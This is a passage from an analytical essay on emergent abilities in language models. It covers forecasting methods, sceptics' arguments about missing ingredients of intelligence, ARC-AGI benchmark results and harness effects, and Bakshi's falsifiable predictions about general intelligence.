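Most of these experiments test memorising. Gu and colleagues saw similar thresholds when they taught models to calculate the slope between two points, but they left harder reasoning for later work. They also expect jumps to be less visible with real data, since the facts in an encyclopedia vary widely in frequency and difficulty. Still, the result undermines one common sceptical inference, because in these experiments a small model's score of zero is almost no evidence of how a model several times larger will score. The result gives optimists only limited support, since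 changing the data had the same effect as adding scale.

### Training the same model hundreds of times

Developers usually train one model of each size, so a published curve cannot show how much depends on luck. A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues trained small networks with different seeds, 200 of each size on addition and 250 of each size on a counting task. The addition networks learned from numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers.

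At many sizes, networks that differed only in their seed fell into two groups, one that mostly failed and one that mostly succeeded. On the counting task, the results from one seed jumped sharply when plotted against size, while those from another formed a nearly straight line. On addition, the share of networks with more than 20% accuracy generally rose gradually with size.

A made-up example shows how a gradual change in probability produces jumps. Suppose the chance of success at five successive sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and someone trains one network of each size. The results have a 57% chance of showing a single clean switch from failure to success. The switch may come at any size after the first, and a second researcher using new seeds may well find it at a different size.

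Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the scoring method had created the two groups. They replaced exact-match accuracy with the largest loss on any token of the answer, which can change only gradually if the token losses do. The two groups still appeared under this metric.

Repeating the full training of a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers instead took two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights. They then trained 80 copies of each model on each of several mixes of news and MMLU exam questions. With 5% exam questions, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero because they did not answer in the right format. With 10%, one group of copies stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more. All 80 copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around chance or better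 on the 10% mix. The copies also formed separate groups when measured by their loss on the exam answers, but not by their loss on the training text.

Since guessing scores 25%, much of this split reflects whether a model can answer a multiple-choice question at all, and less of it reflects knowledge of law or chemistry. Replacing two layers is also only a substitute for training a model from the start. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) comes closer to normal training, with ten separately trained models at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Abilities appeared abruptly in these models, at points in training that varied randomly.

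The results contradict part of each side's position in the dispute over metrics. The split remained under continuous scoring, so the metric cannot be its only cause. But some smaller networks had already succeeded, so the size at which a published curve jumps need not be the smallest size at which a model can learn the task. There was still a minimum, because single-layer networks never learned to handle longer sums, however wide they were, and successful networks appeared abruptly at three layers.

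### Thousands of models on one curve

Sun and Wang (2025) instead analysed models that other people had already trained. According to Berti and colleagues, they used two datasets from a public leaderboard, one with 1,186 models on six benchmarks and the other with 4,569 models on six harder ones. Sun and Wang fitted curves of performance against size while allowing for differences between architectures. None of the twelve curves had the sharp transition that Wei and colleagues described, though some were U-shaped or wavy. Gains levelled off at around 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and around 84 billion on the harder ones, and scores on three of the harder ones declined beyond that size.

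The statistical method fits smooth curves by design, so it would have rounded off a step, though a very steep one should still have looked steep. Leaderboard models also differ in much more than size. A larger model may be older or trained on less text, so the declines are poor evidence that scale itself stopped helping.

The four studies seem to contradict one another, but they plotted different things.

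| Study | What varies along the curve | What the results describe | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Training loss, with the same training text | Saved copies of a few models | Flat, then a gradual climb |
| Gu and colleagues | Model size or share of biographies | Equally common facts | A sharp rise |
| Zhao and colleagues | Model size or data mix | Many runs with different seeds | Two groups, with a gradually rising chance of success |
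| Sun and Wang | Model size | Thousands of models from many developers | Gradual, with some declines |

An exam score can rise smoothly with model size even if models learn each fact suddenly, as in the experiments with biographies. An exam covers thousands of facts, some common and some rare, and models learn them at different threshold sizes, so the score climbs gradually. Near each threshold, the random seed may determine whether a particular model has learned the fact. Averaging over developers with different data spreads the thresholds out further. Individual models may therefore jump even though the leaderboard curves are smooth, and a jump in one model does not show that models in general will jump at that size.

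One real disagreement remains over whether models with the same training loss perform the same. Du and colleagues concluded that they do, but Zhao and colleagues found a split in exam results with no matching split in training loss. Du and colleagues trained only one model of each size in their main experiment, so they could not have seen the effect of the random seed there.

### Forecasting from very rare successes

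Whether researchers can forecast a jump depends partly on how closely they examine smaller models. Hu and colleagues (2023) developed PassUntil, a method for tasks on which small models seem to fail completely. As Berti and colleagues explain, it estimates the probability of success by sampling a very large number of answers.

The forecaster gives a small model the same question repeatedly until it produces a correct answer. If this typically takes 10,000 attempts, the success rate is about 1 in 10,000. The forecaster does the same for other questions and other small models, fits a curve of success rate against model size, and extends the curve to predict a larger model's success rate.

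Suppose the success rate is 1 in 10,000 at 100 million parameters and 1 in 100 at 1 billion. If the negative logarithm of the rate follows a power law, it halves with every tenfold increase in size, so each rate is the square root of the one before. The forecast is 10% at 10 billion parameters and about 32% at 100 billion. Someone who gave each model one attempt at each of 100 questions would see scores of roughly 0, 1, 10 and 32, and might well find the last two surprising.

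Hu and colleagues tested the method only on models with up to 2.4 billion parameters. The method also requires tasks on which guessing rarely succeeds. On a four-option exam, a model guessing at random is right a quarter of the time, which hides any rare real successes. The method could also fail on thresholds like those for the biographies. If a small model has stored nothing about a person, its occasional correct answers are lucky guesses, and their frequency can't be used to predict what a larger model will store.

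### Forecasting by fine-tuning small models

Snell and colleagues (2024) tried to bring the jump forward into models that already exist. Their method, which Berti and colleagues also describe, works roughly as follows:

1. Take several models that are too small to do the task.
2. Fine-tune them on examples of it. The fine-tuned models start to beat chance at a smaller size than untuned ones would.
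3. Measure how far the threshold moves, and fit a formula that relates it to the fine-tuning.
4. Use the formula to estimate where the threshold lies without any fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues tested their forecasting method on benchmarks where researchers had already seen jumps, and could anticipate an ability in models up to about four times larger in scale. That is useful to a developer planning its next model, but GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition came over a thirteenfold increase in parameters. They also found that OpenLLaMA models trained on better data acquired abilities earlier, so a forecast made with one dataset may be wrong for models trained on another.

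Fine-tuning may bring out an ability the small model already had, or it may teach the model the task. Either way, the forecast can turn out wrong, because it is about a larger model that nobody has fine-tuned.

### Forecasting through the loss

In a third method, Chen and colleagues (2024) fitted one curve to predict training loss from compute and another to predict benchmark performance from loss. Berti and colleagues report relative errors of 5% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 10% for one with 13 billion. If the true score were 50%, these would be errors of 2.5 and 5 percentage points. Forecasting performance directly from compute was considerably less accurate.

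The second curve is informative only if some of the models used to fit it have already begun to improve on the task. In the experiments of Du and colleagues, models with a loss above 2.2 all scored near chance on MMLU, so their scores could not have shown that improvement would begin at 2.2. Once researchers know the threshold, the scaling law for loss gives the model size needed to reach it. They can therefore use this method to predict how far a known ability will improve, but not to predict that a new ability will appear.

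Flat averages can also hide changes that a forecaster could use. Wu and Lo (2024) sorted MMLU questions into ten groups by difficulty. On hard questions, performance first fell with scale and later rose. On easy ones, it rose, dipped and rose again. For a while the two trends cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat. Wu and Lo fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions and predicted the later rise better than the usual S-shaped curve did. But they sorted the questions using results they already had, so this was easier than forecasting an ability on an untested benchmark.

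Ye and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on past BIG-Bench results to predict missing ones, and compared its accuracy on emergent tasks and others. Its predictions explained more than 95% of the variation when the missing results were a random sample, but were less accurate for unfamiliar combinations of task and model family. Emergent abilities were harder to predict than others, though not impossible. Predictability is therefore a matter of degree, and depends on which results the forecaster has already seen.

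OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 claimed that the model's performance could be predicted from runs using less than a ten-thousandth of its compute. The company acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. Because it did not disclose its method, outsiders can't count this as a success for any particular one.

### Two models with the same loss and different abilities

Forecasts based on loss depend on it remaining a good guide to ability. Elhady and colleagues (2025) found a case where it was not. According to Berti and colleagues, Elhady's team took Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model trained mainly on English, and trained it further on Basque, Arabic or Indonesian. They trained one version on only the new language and another on the new language mixed with 20% English.

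The two versions reached almost the same perplexity (the exponential of the loss) in the new language, so they predicted its text about equally well. Yet their scores on multiple-choice benchmarks differed by up to seven percentage points. In Basque, the version with some English improved by eight points between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other never made a similar gain.

Elhady and colleagues traced the difference to learning from examples in the prompt. They wrote simple puzzles without natural language, such as picking the largest number in a list, where the model had to work out the task from a few solved cases. The version trained without English lost nearly all of this ability within 2,000 steps, while the version trained with English kept more than 94% of it. Limiting how far the weights moved from their original values also prevented the failure, as did including English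 only in the first tenth of training.

Berti and colleagues seem to go too far when they say that this directly contradicts Du and colleagues, who limited their claim to models with the same training text, tokens and architecture. The two Llama versions had different training text. Du and colleagues stated this restriction in the original paper, so they did not invent it to explain away a failure. But the case does refute the broader claim that models with equal loss will have equal abilities. Optimists need something like that claim to infer new abilities from a falling loss curve, whatever the data.

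The case gives sceptics evidence that a model can predict text well without an ability that usually accompanies good prediction. But the original Llama model had the ability, and a little English was enough to preserve it, so the case does not show that scale or training can never supply it.

### Sensitivity to small changes

Some writers think such forecasts are hopeless in principle. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, says it is "practically impossible" to predict when a network will acquire an ability. He compares neural networks to the weather, where small differences grow into large ones. In one study he cites, changing a single starting weight by about one part in ten billion could affect a network as much as choosing all the weights again at random.

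This is a good reason to doubt precise forecasts about a single training run near a threshold, but it does not rule out forecasts about many runs. The networks that Zhao and colleagues trained were sensitive to the seed, but the share that succeeded changed gradually with size. A forecaster who cannot tell whether the next model will learn a task could still predict that 50 to 70 of 80 runs will learn it, and a result of 20 would show the forecast was wrong.

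## The claim that an essential ingredient is missing

Some sceptics think current methods lack an essential ingredient and so cannot produce certain abilities at any scale. They therefore expect some forecasts based on scale to fail, however carefully researchers make them. They disagree about what is missing, but the main candidates are symbol manipulation, grounding in the world, causal models, a body, and the ability to keep learning after training ends.

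### The main candidates

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning (the training of large neural networks), argues for using symbol manipulation in AI. A rule for multiplication contains variables, so it works for any two numbers. A network that has only generalised from examples may do well on similar problems and badly on others. *Math is hard* (Marcus, 2023) discusses MathGLM, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 50 million records of arithmetic. The model still made mistakes, and Marcus remarked that 70% would be a great success rate for free throws but a terrible one for multiplication. He recommends neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, databases or programs.

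Another candidate is grounding, a connection between a system's symbols and the things they stand for. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that text cannot provide enough of it. 杨 (2026) reports LeCun's calculation in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, which LeCun rounds to 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes per second, for a total of about 115 terabytes. By this calculation, the child has taken in as much data through sight alone as the largest models get from nearly all the public text on the internet.

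Bytes are a poor measure of what someone can learn, though. Successive glimpses of the same room are almost identical, while a page of text may condense years of work. Children born blind develop human intelligence without any of this visual data. The calculation shows that text is a smaller source of data than people may assume, but not that sight is necessary.

LeCun has other evidence. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he told an audience in Seoul that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. He thinks language models do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, unlike most of the physical world. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he left Meta to build "world models", systems that learn to predict what will happen in the physical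 world, including the results of their own actions.

Some sceptics, most famously the computer scientist Judea Pearl, say the missing ingredient is a causal model. A falling barometer reliably precedes a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one, and someone who had only watched barometers could not be sure of this. Different causal structures can produce the same observations, so learning to predict observations is not enough to tell them apart. This argument is strong for a system that only observes, but weaker for language models, because their training text describes many experiments and a model with access to tools can run its own.

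The argument for embodiment is that people build abstract concepts out of bodily experience, as when they speak of grasping an idea. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, distinguishes embodiment from grounding. A robot with faulty sensors has a body but poor grounding, and a system might be grounded through instruments without having anything like a biological body. Bakshi accepts that the case for requiring embodiment in every possible intelligence is weaker than the case for requiring grounding.

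The last candidate is continual learning. Rich Sutton, whose *Bitter Lesson* many scale optimists cite, argued in a 2025 interview with Patel that language models imitate people and do not learn from their own experience as they work. No training set can cover the details of every workplace, so a system that replaces an employee has to learn them on the job. But it may not need to change its weights. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that plays unfamiliar puzzle games and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. It scored 75.56% on a public leaderboard without training on the test games. A sceptic who considers continual learning essential has to decide whether saving notes in this way counts as continual learning.

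In his late 2025 essay *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, Marcus called for neurosymbolic AI, world models and causality together. A longer list makes it more likely that something on it is missing. It also makes the general claim harder to refute, because a sceptic can move to the next candidate when one is ruled out.

### Pinker's two questions

In 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked the psychologist Steven Pinker whether larger models would stop making the mistakes that Marcus and Ernest Davis had found in GPT-3. Pinker doubted it, because he thought enormous training sets could at best compensate for the lack of a world model.

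He also separated the question of whether the human mind works like GPT-3 from the question of whether scaling up such models is a good way to build AI, which people often merge. He pointed out that GPT-3 needed half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children speak fairly well after three years. This is good evidence that children learn differently, but it has little bearing on the second question because, as Pinker noted, a machine can match or exceed a natural system while working in another way.

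His position on the second question is harder to test. He said that even if each model avoided its predecessor's blunders, this would not show that the models were approaching general intelligence, a concept he considers meaningless. But if the concept is meaningless, nobody can show that the models lack an essential part of it either. The same problem arises for what Oldenburg and colleagues call the pluralist view, that intelligence is many unrelated capacities. A pluralist can consistently say that a model lacks what it needs for a particular task, but not that it lacks the essential ingredient of intelligence.

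Pinker also made some claims that anyone could check. He observed that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs, and connected this to its inability to represent intentions. People now use its successors for both.

### Searle and Penrose

Two older arguments are meant to show that no computer program could have the missing ingredient. The American philosopher John Searle published the first, known as the Chinese room, in 1980. He imagined sitting in a room and answering written questions in Chinese, a language he didn't know, by following an English rulebook for matching the shapes of the characters. His answers would be as good as a native speaker's, but he would understand none of them. He would be doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, so he concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

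Some critics replied that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese even if the man does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and still not understand Chinese. Others suggested putting the program in a robot with cameras, but Searle answered that the cameras would only send more symbols into the room. The grounding that LeCun wants would therefore not have satisfied him.

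Searle's thought experiment assumes from the start that the program behaves perfectly. No test result can therefore refute his conclusion, so his critics have to find a mistake in his reasoning. For the same reason, his argument gives no grounds for expecting a program to fail at anything. A sceptic who cites Searle to predict that language models will never do original research is using an argument about understanding to support a claim about performance.

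The British mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose seems to run more risk of being proved wrong. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he argued that mathematical insight is not computable, which suggests that mathematicians can do something that no computer can.

He relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Let F be a formal system, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof that a computer could apply, and suppose it is strong enough for basic arithmetic. If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then there is a true sentence about whole numbers, G(F), that F cannot prove. In simplified form, Penrose then reasons as follows:

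1. Suppose that some system F captures every method by which mathematicians can establish truths about numbers.
2. Mathematicians can see that their methods are sound, so they know that F is consistent.
3. They can therefore see that G(F) is true.
4. F cannot prove G(F), so it does not capture all their methods after all.

Critics mostly attack the second step. If a program described all our mathematical reasoning, it might be too complicated for us to recognise it as ours or to tell whether it was consistent. Then we, like the machine, could not establish G(F).

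In 2026, AI systems helped to prove several famous conjectures. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Anthropic's Claude. The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines, according to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026).

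None of these proofs contradicts Penrose's argument. If a theorem has a proof in a standard formal system, a very simple program with no insight would eventually find it by listing every possible proof in order of length and checking each one, though this could take an absurdly long time. Penrose's argument is about everything that mathematicians could ever establish. A program can print any finite list of theorems, if only by storing the list, so no finite record of discoveries, whether by people or machines, can prove whether people do something non-computable.

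The proofs do refute the more practical claim that computers will never solve great open problems because they lack the necessary insight. Someone who held this view might still say that the insight in the Riemann proof came from Alpöge. People can test that reply by examining who suggested which steps.

### Inferring the ingredient from failures

In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (2024), Marcus reviewed the claims in his best-known essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, and marked most of them "still true". Some were easy to check, such as the claim that AI had not replaced a single radiologist. The claim that we were still a long way from machines that can "genuinely understand human language" was harder to check, because he gave no test for genuine understanding.

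Marcus's claim about multiplication has the same problem. The subtitle of *Math is hard* states that no amount of training data makes language models "truly understand multiplication". Suppose a model correctly multiplied a million pairs of 20-digit numbers without a calculator. If this would count as true understanding, the claim is testable. Otherwise, he would have to say what else is needed, as Krakauer and colleagues try to do with their notion of "emergent intelligence".

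Marcus came closer to a testable claim in another essay from 2022. He described an experiment by Laura Ruis and colleagues that tested whether models understand what people imply. For example, answering "Did you leave fingerprints?" with "I wore gloves" implies "no". The best model was right 80.6% of the time, and Marcus wrote that a plateau at about 80% on even one such important task might be "game over for scaling". This claim specifies a task and a score, and lacks only a rule for how long scores must stay flat to count as a plateau. His more recent criticism, such as *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), is largely about cost, profit and reliability, which are easier to measure than understanding.

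Failures can be evidence for a missing ingredient only if successes would be evidence against it. Let M be the claim that the ingredient is missing. By the rules of probability,

P(M) = P(M|fail) × P(fail) + P(M|pass) × P(pass).

The current probability of M is thus the average of its probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is, so a pass must lower it if a failure would raise it. Suppose a sceptic gives M a probability of 60%, and thinks a model has a 90% chance of failing a certain test if M is true and a 30% chance if M is false. A failure raises the probability of M to about 82%, and a pass lowers it to about 18%. A sceptic who would stay at 60% after a pass must think a pass is equally likely whether or not M is true, in which case the earlier failures were not evidence for M.

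Sceptics can reasonably reply that a test is only a proxy for an ability. Bakshi cites a study by Mancoridis and colleagues, who found that models could pass tests on the definitions of concepts while their representations of those concepts were incoherent. He also notes that GPT-4 matched or beat people on most standard tests of theory of mind, but that in other experiments performance fell substantially when researchers reworded the questions.

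This reply makes a pass weaker evidence, but not worthless. Someone who understands a concept will rarely fail an easy question about it, while someone who doesn't may often guess correctly, so a failure on an easy question is stronger evidence than a pass. But the sceptic has to apply the same standard before and after the result. If the reworded questions are a better test, the sceptic should become even less confident when a model passes those too.

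### ARC-AGI as a test case

Much of this dispute has been about ARC-AGI, a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, so he wanted puzzles that nobody could solve from memory. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The third version is a set of small games without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning, then win in as few moves as possible.

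*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that AI systems stayed below 20% on the first version of the ARC-AGI benchmark until 2024. In December of that year, OpenAI's o3 scored about 87.5%. Chollet's team released a harder version in March 2025. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* (2025) reports that o3 scored 3% on it, while the average person scored 60%. The 3% came from a medium setting, because o3 timed out or gave no answer on most tasks at its highest setting. The third version came out in March 2026.

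| Version | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Below 20% until 2024 | About 87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1% (leading models, March 2026) | 100% with an adapted setup, 70.3% with the standard one (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* says that early results on the benchmark's third version reveal that models "lack the autonomous learning capabilities central to human intelligence". If those low scores were evidence that models lacked these capabilities, the later high scores are evidence that models have gained them.

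The designers had been fairly careful about what a pass would mean. Chollet wrote in 2019 that the first version could measure a human-like form of general fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. A 2024 prize announcement went further and placed a solution on the critical path to artificial general intelligence (AGI). But before Astra's success, *ARC-AGI-2 overview with Francois Chollet* (2025) had already described the tests as a measure of progress towards AGI and explained that a high score does not show that a system has reached it.

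Before releasing the third version, the organisers also wrote more specifically, in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), that success would require new capabilities: "exploration, planning, memory, goal acquisition, and alignment". If so, Astra's score is evidence that it has all five, at least in small turn-based games. Faisal reports that the organisers now think four of them, all except alignment, also contributed to the year's mathematical proofs.

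Chollet gave the gap between AI and human-level intelligence an end point in December 2024 by writing that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) later called the gap "definitionally a moving target", which on its own sounds like a way to avoid ever admitting that it has closed. Chollet's criterion becomes testable once someone limits the search, for example to the tasks that a particular team can devise in a year.

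The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will target an "invention gap" with tasks that require genuinely new ideas. A low score will still show that AI lacks something ordinary people have if ordinary people can do these tasks easily, but not if only unusually inventive people can.

### Memorisation as an explanation

The foundation also reinterpreted high scores on the first two versions. It believes that developers, deliberately or not, trained their models on enough similar puzzles to reduce the need for reasoning. A developer can ask a model to invent and solve puzzles, check the solutions automatically, train the model on the correct ones, and repeat this millions of times.

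Its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. ARC puzzles use these numbers for those colours, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, but it does not show how much of the score came from that training. The same paper treats progress on ARC-AGI-2 as confirming that recent models excel at reasoning, so the foundation evidently does not attribute the whole improvement to memorisation.

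If models rely on memorisation, they should do badly on tasks unlike any they have trained on. Results on the third version seemed to confirm this in March 2026, when leading models scored under 1%. By September, one of them had scored 99.9%. Developers may have trained their models on similar games in the meantime, since anyone can play some of the test's games online. To find out, someone could commission new games from other designers and give them to a model whose training had already ended. If the model passed and a sceptic still insisted that something similar must have been in the training data, the sceptic's claim would no longer be testable.

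### Which setup counts

A model needs surrounding software, called a harness, to play the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from September 2026 with two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward the notes the model saves. The other, a "provider adapter", also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with the provider adapter, at about $19,000.

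Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the standard harness at maximum effort. People had also widely compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the standard harness.

The harness clearly matters, but the headline goes too far. In July, OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by turning on the same two features. Three times Sol's standard score of 7.8% is only about 23%, so the newer model must account for much of the difference. The standard scores, which are directly comparable, also rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Faisal gives 81.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

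The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and ARC Prize uses it for that purpose. The adapter is legitimate for finding out whether current methods can produce a system that passes. *ARC-AGI-3* defines beating the test as an "AI system" matching human efficiency on new games, averaged over all the private ones. It does not count internal reasoning or tool calls as moves. Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. A strict reader could still object that ARC Prize used what it calls the semi-private games, and that the $700,000 prize for an entry that can run offline remains unclaimed.

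A sceptic might reply that memory was the missing ingredient and that OpenAI's engineers supplied it through the adapter. This is reasonable, but it implies that the ingredient is no longer missing and that ordinary engineering was enough to add it.

### Who gets the credit for a hybrid system

Sceptics sometimes point out, correctly, that people can notice a gap without knowing how to fill it. Ships' doctors learned that citrus fruit cured scurvy long before chemists isolated vitamin C. But the doctors could test the cure by giving lemons to some sailors and not to others, and seeing who recovered. The equivalent test in AI is to add the proposed ingredient to one of two otherwise similar systems and compare them.

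Marcus usually argues from successful systems instead. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months* (2025), he counted DeepSeek's R1 as partly neurosymbolic because its training used rules to check some kinds of answers. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026), he made the same claim about Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Its leaked source code contained a 3,167-line central program, much of which was if-then rules with 486 branch points. He concluded that Claude Code was better because it was neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

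Nearly all software contains if-then rules, so their presence in a good system does not show what made it good. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) calls neurosymbolic AI a "broad church". If the term covers every network that calls a calculator or whose developers used a rule to grade its answers, it covers nearly every modern system, and the claim that progress requires neurosymbolic AI rules out almost nothing.

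A stronger form of Marcus's claim about Claude Code could be tested by running the same program with a much weaker model, then running the original model with a much simpler program. Dividing the credit between the two would still be difficult. Suppose a system scores 80% as a whole, 40% without its rules and 0% without its network. The rules seem to contribute 40 points and the network 80, which adds up to more than the system scored. Each part makes the other more useful, so there is no single correct division.

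Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, did test the parts separately. Their program AlexNot, which contains no neural network, scored 13.33% on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Combining it with NVARC, a neural system that won the 2025 competition with 24.03%, raised the score to 31.53%. The three scores come from different sets of puzzles, so the exact gain is uncertain, but this is the right sort of evidence that explicit rules can help a network.

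It does not show that they are essential. The best entry in the 2026 competition scored 91.25%, and a small model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. Frieder, whose system scored 87.22% there, says the result came from many complementary choices and "not from any single component". Optimists have the same problem when they attribute such a system's score to scale.

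Credit is harder to assign in Astra's case. ARC Prize observed that it turned unfamiliar games into logical rules and invented a compact notation to keep track of them. Marcus (2026), who had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, called this "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He stressed that he did not know how robust the ability was, and he expected Astra to have trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

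Marcus claims that good reasoning requires symbolic models of the world, and that networks will not acquire such models unless engineers build in the means to construct them. Astra's behaviour supports the first claim. If Astra learned to write its notation through training, its success counts against the second claim and supports the optimists who expected large networks to learn to use symbols. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about the system for outsiders to be sure whether it did.

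### Bakshi's five predictions

Bakshi goes further than most sceptics in saying what would prove him wrong. He lists 23 constraints on general intelligence, including grounding, causal reasoning, embodiment and the ability to take part in institutions. He argues that progress on one does not carry over to the others, and concludes that neither a single new architecture nor continued scaling can produce AGI. He then makes five predictions and says what would disconfirm each.

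| Prediction | What would disconfirm it |
|---|---|
| 1. Progress on grounding will not carry over to causal reasoning | A rank correlation above 0.7 between the two, across at least ten families of leading models within twelve months |
| 2. Cultural transmission and institutional intelligence will vary together more closely than either does with causal reasoning | Causal reasoning correlates about as strongly with cultural transmission, across at least ten comparisons |
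| 3. No single advance will bring proportional gains on physical tasks and formal reasoning | One model gains on both, within a factor of two, without special fine-tuning |
| 4. Training with incentive-compatible objectives, which make honesty the best strategy, will improve coordination between agents | A comparable model with standard training does as well over at least five evaluations |
| 5. No single innovation will bring gains on several constraints | One innovation brings significant gains on at least three constraints, at two or more levels |

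The first prediction could easily fail, because models that are better at one thing tend to be better at others. But ten families are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. If the measured value were 0.7, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. Bakshi also warns that shared training data can make scores rise together, and says that only model families that differ in the relevant respect should count. The warning is sound, but he doesn't say how to identify such families, so a defender could use it to dismiss almost any high correlation.

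The second prediction has the opposite weakness and would probably fail even if it were true. Bakshi counts it as disconfirmed if the correlation with causal reasoning falls within the 95% confidence interval of the other correlation. Because the sample is only ten models, even a correlation of 0.9 has an interval of about 0.6 to 0.98.

Whether the third fails may depend on the measure. Suppose a model improves from 40% to 60% on robot tasks and from 80% to 90% on mathematics. The gains are 20 and 10 points, which are just within a factor of two of each other. The gains relative to the starting scores are 50% and 12.5%, which differ by a factor of four. The shares of errors removed are 33% and 50%, which are within a factor of two. Bakshi does not say which measure he means.

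The fourth prediction is the closest to a controlled experiment. It could turn out to be false, although five evaluations may be too few to detect a modest benefit. It is also weaker than the theory. Bakshi calls such incentives necessary, but the prediction is only that they help, which an optimist could accept without changing their view.

The fifth is the easiest to protect from refutation. Developers change many things between one model and the next, so a defender can attribute any broad improvement to several innovations. To prevent this, Bakshi would need to name an innovation before anyone tested it.

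He describes the benchmarks in his predictions as illustrative and allows replacements of "comparable difficulty and coverage". This is sensible because old benchmarks become too easy, but someone should choose the replacements before seeing the scores.

His own example, ARC-AGI, shows how quickly such evidence can become outdated. He says that models mastered one version of the test and then fell back to about 24% on its successor, without closing the gap in efficiency. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 84.6% on that successor in February 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% in November. Models took about five years to reach high scores on the first version, about eleven months on the second, and six months on the third, which measures efficiency directly.

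All five of Bakshi's predictions are falsifiable, a standard few participants in this debate try to meet. But none of the predictions tests his claim about scaling. They concern whether abilities improve together and whether particular innovations help. A larger model could surpass people at everything on his list even if its abilities improved at different rates. To test the scaling claim, he would have to name a score that no model built with current methods will reach, however much compute its developers use.

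## Changes inside the network as a test of emergence

Much of the dispute over missing ingredients is about how a network reaches its score, which even a high score does not show. Krakauer and colleagues therefore look inside the network for the coarse-grained variables that their definition of emergence requires. Anyone who knows those variables can predict the network's behaviour without examining individual weights, much as engineers can design a bridge without quantum mechanics.

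They list five conditions and expect at least some of them to hold:

1. **Scaling:** adding more components of the same general kind produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description.
2. **Criticality:** the system changes rapidly, as in a phase transition, and its new organisation needs a new description.
3. **Compression:** the system uses compressed internal representations to work more accurately or efficiently.
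4. **Novel bases:** the system finds a small set of building blocks, like an alphabet, with which it can encode regularities.
5. **Generalisation:** what the system learned on one task helps it with different ones.

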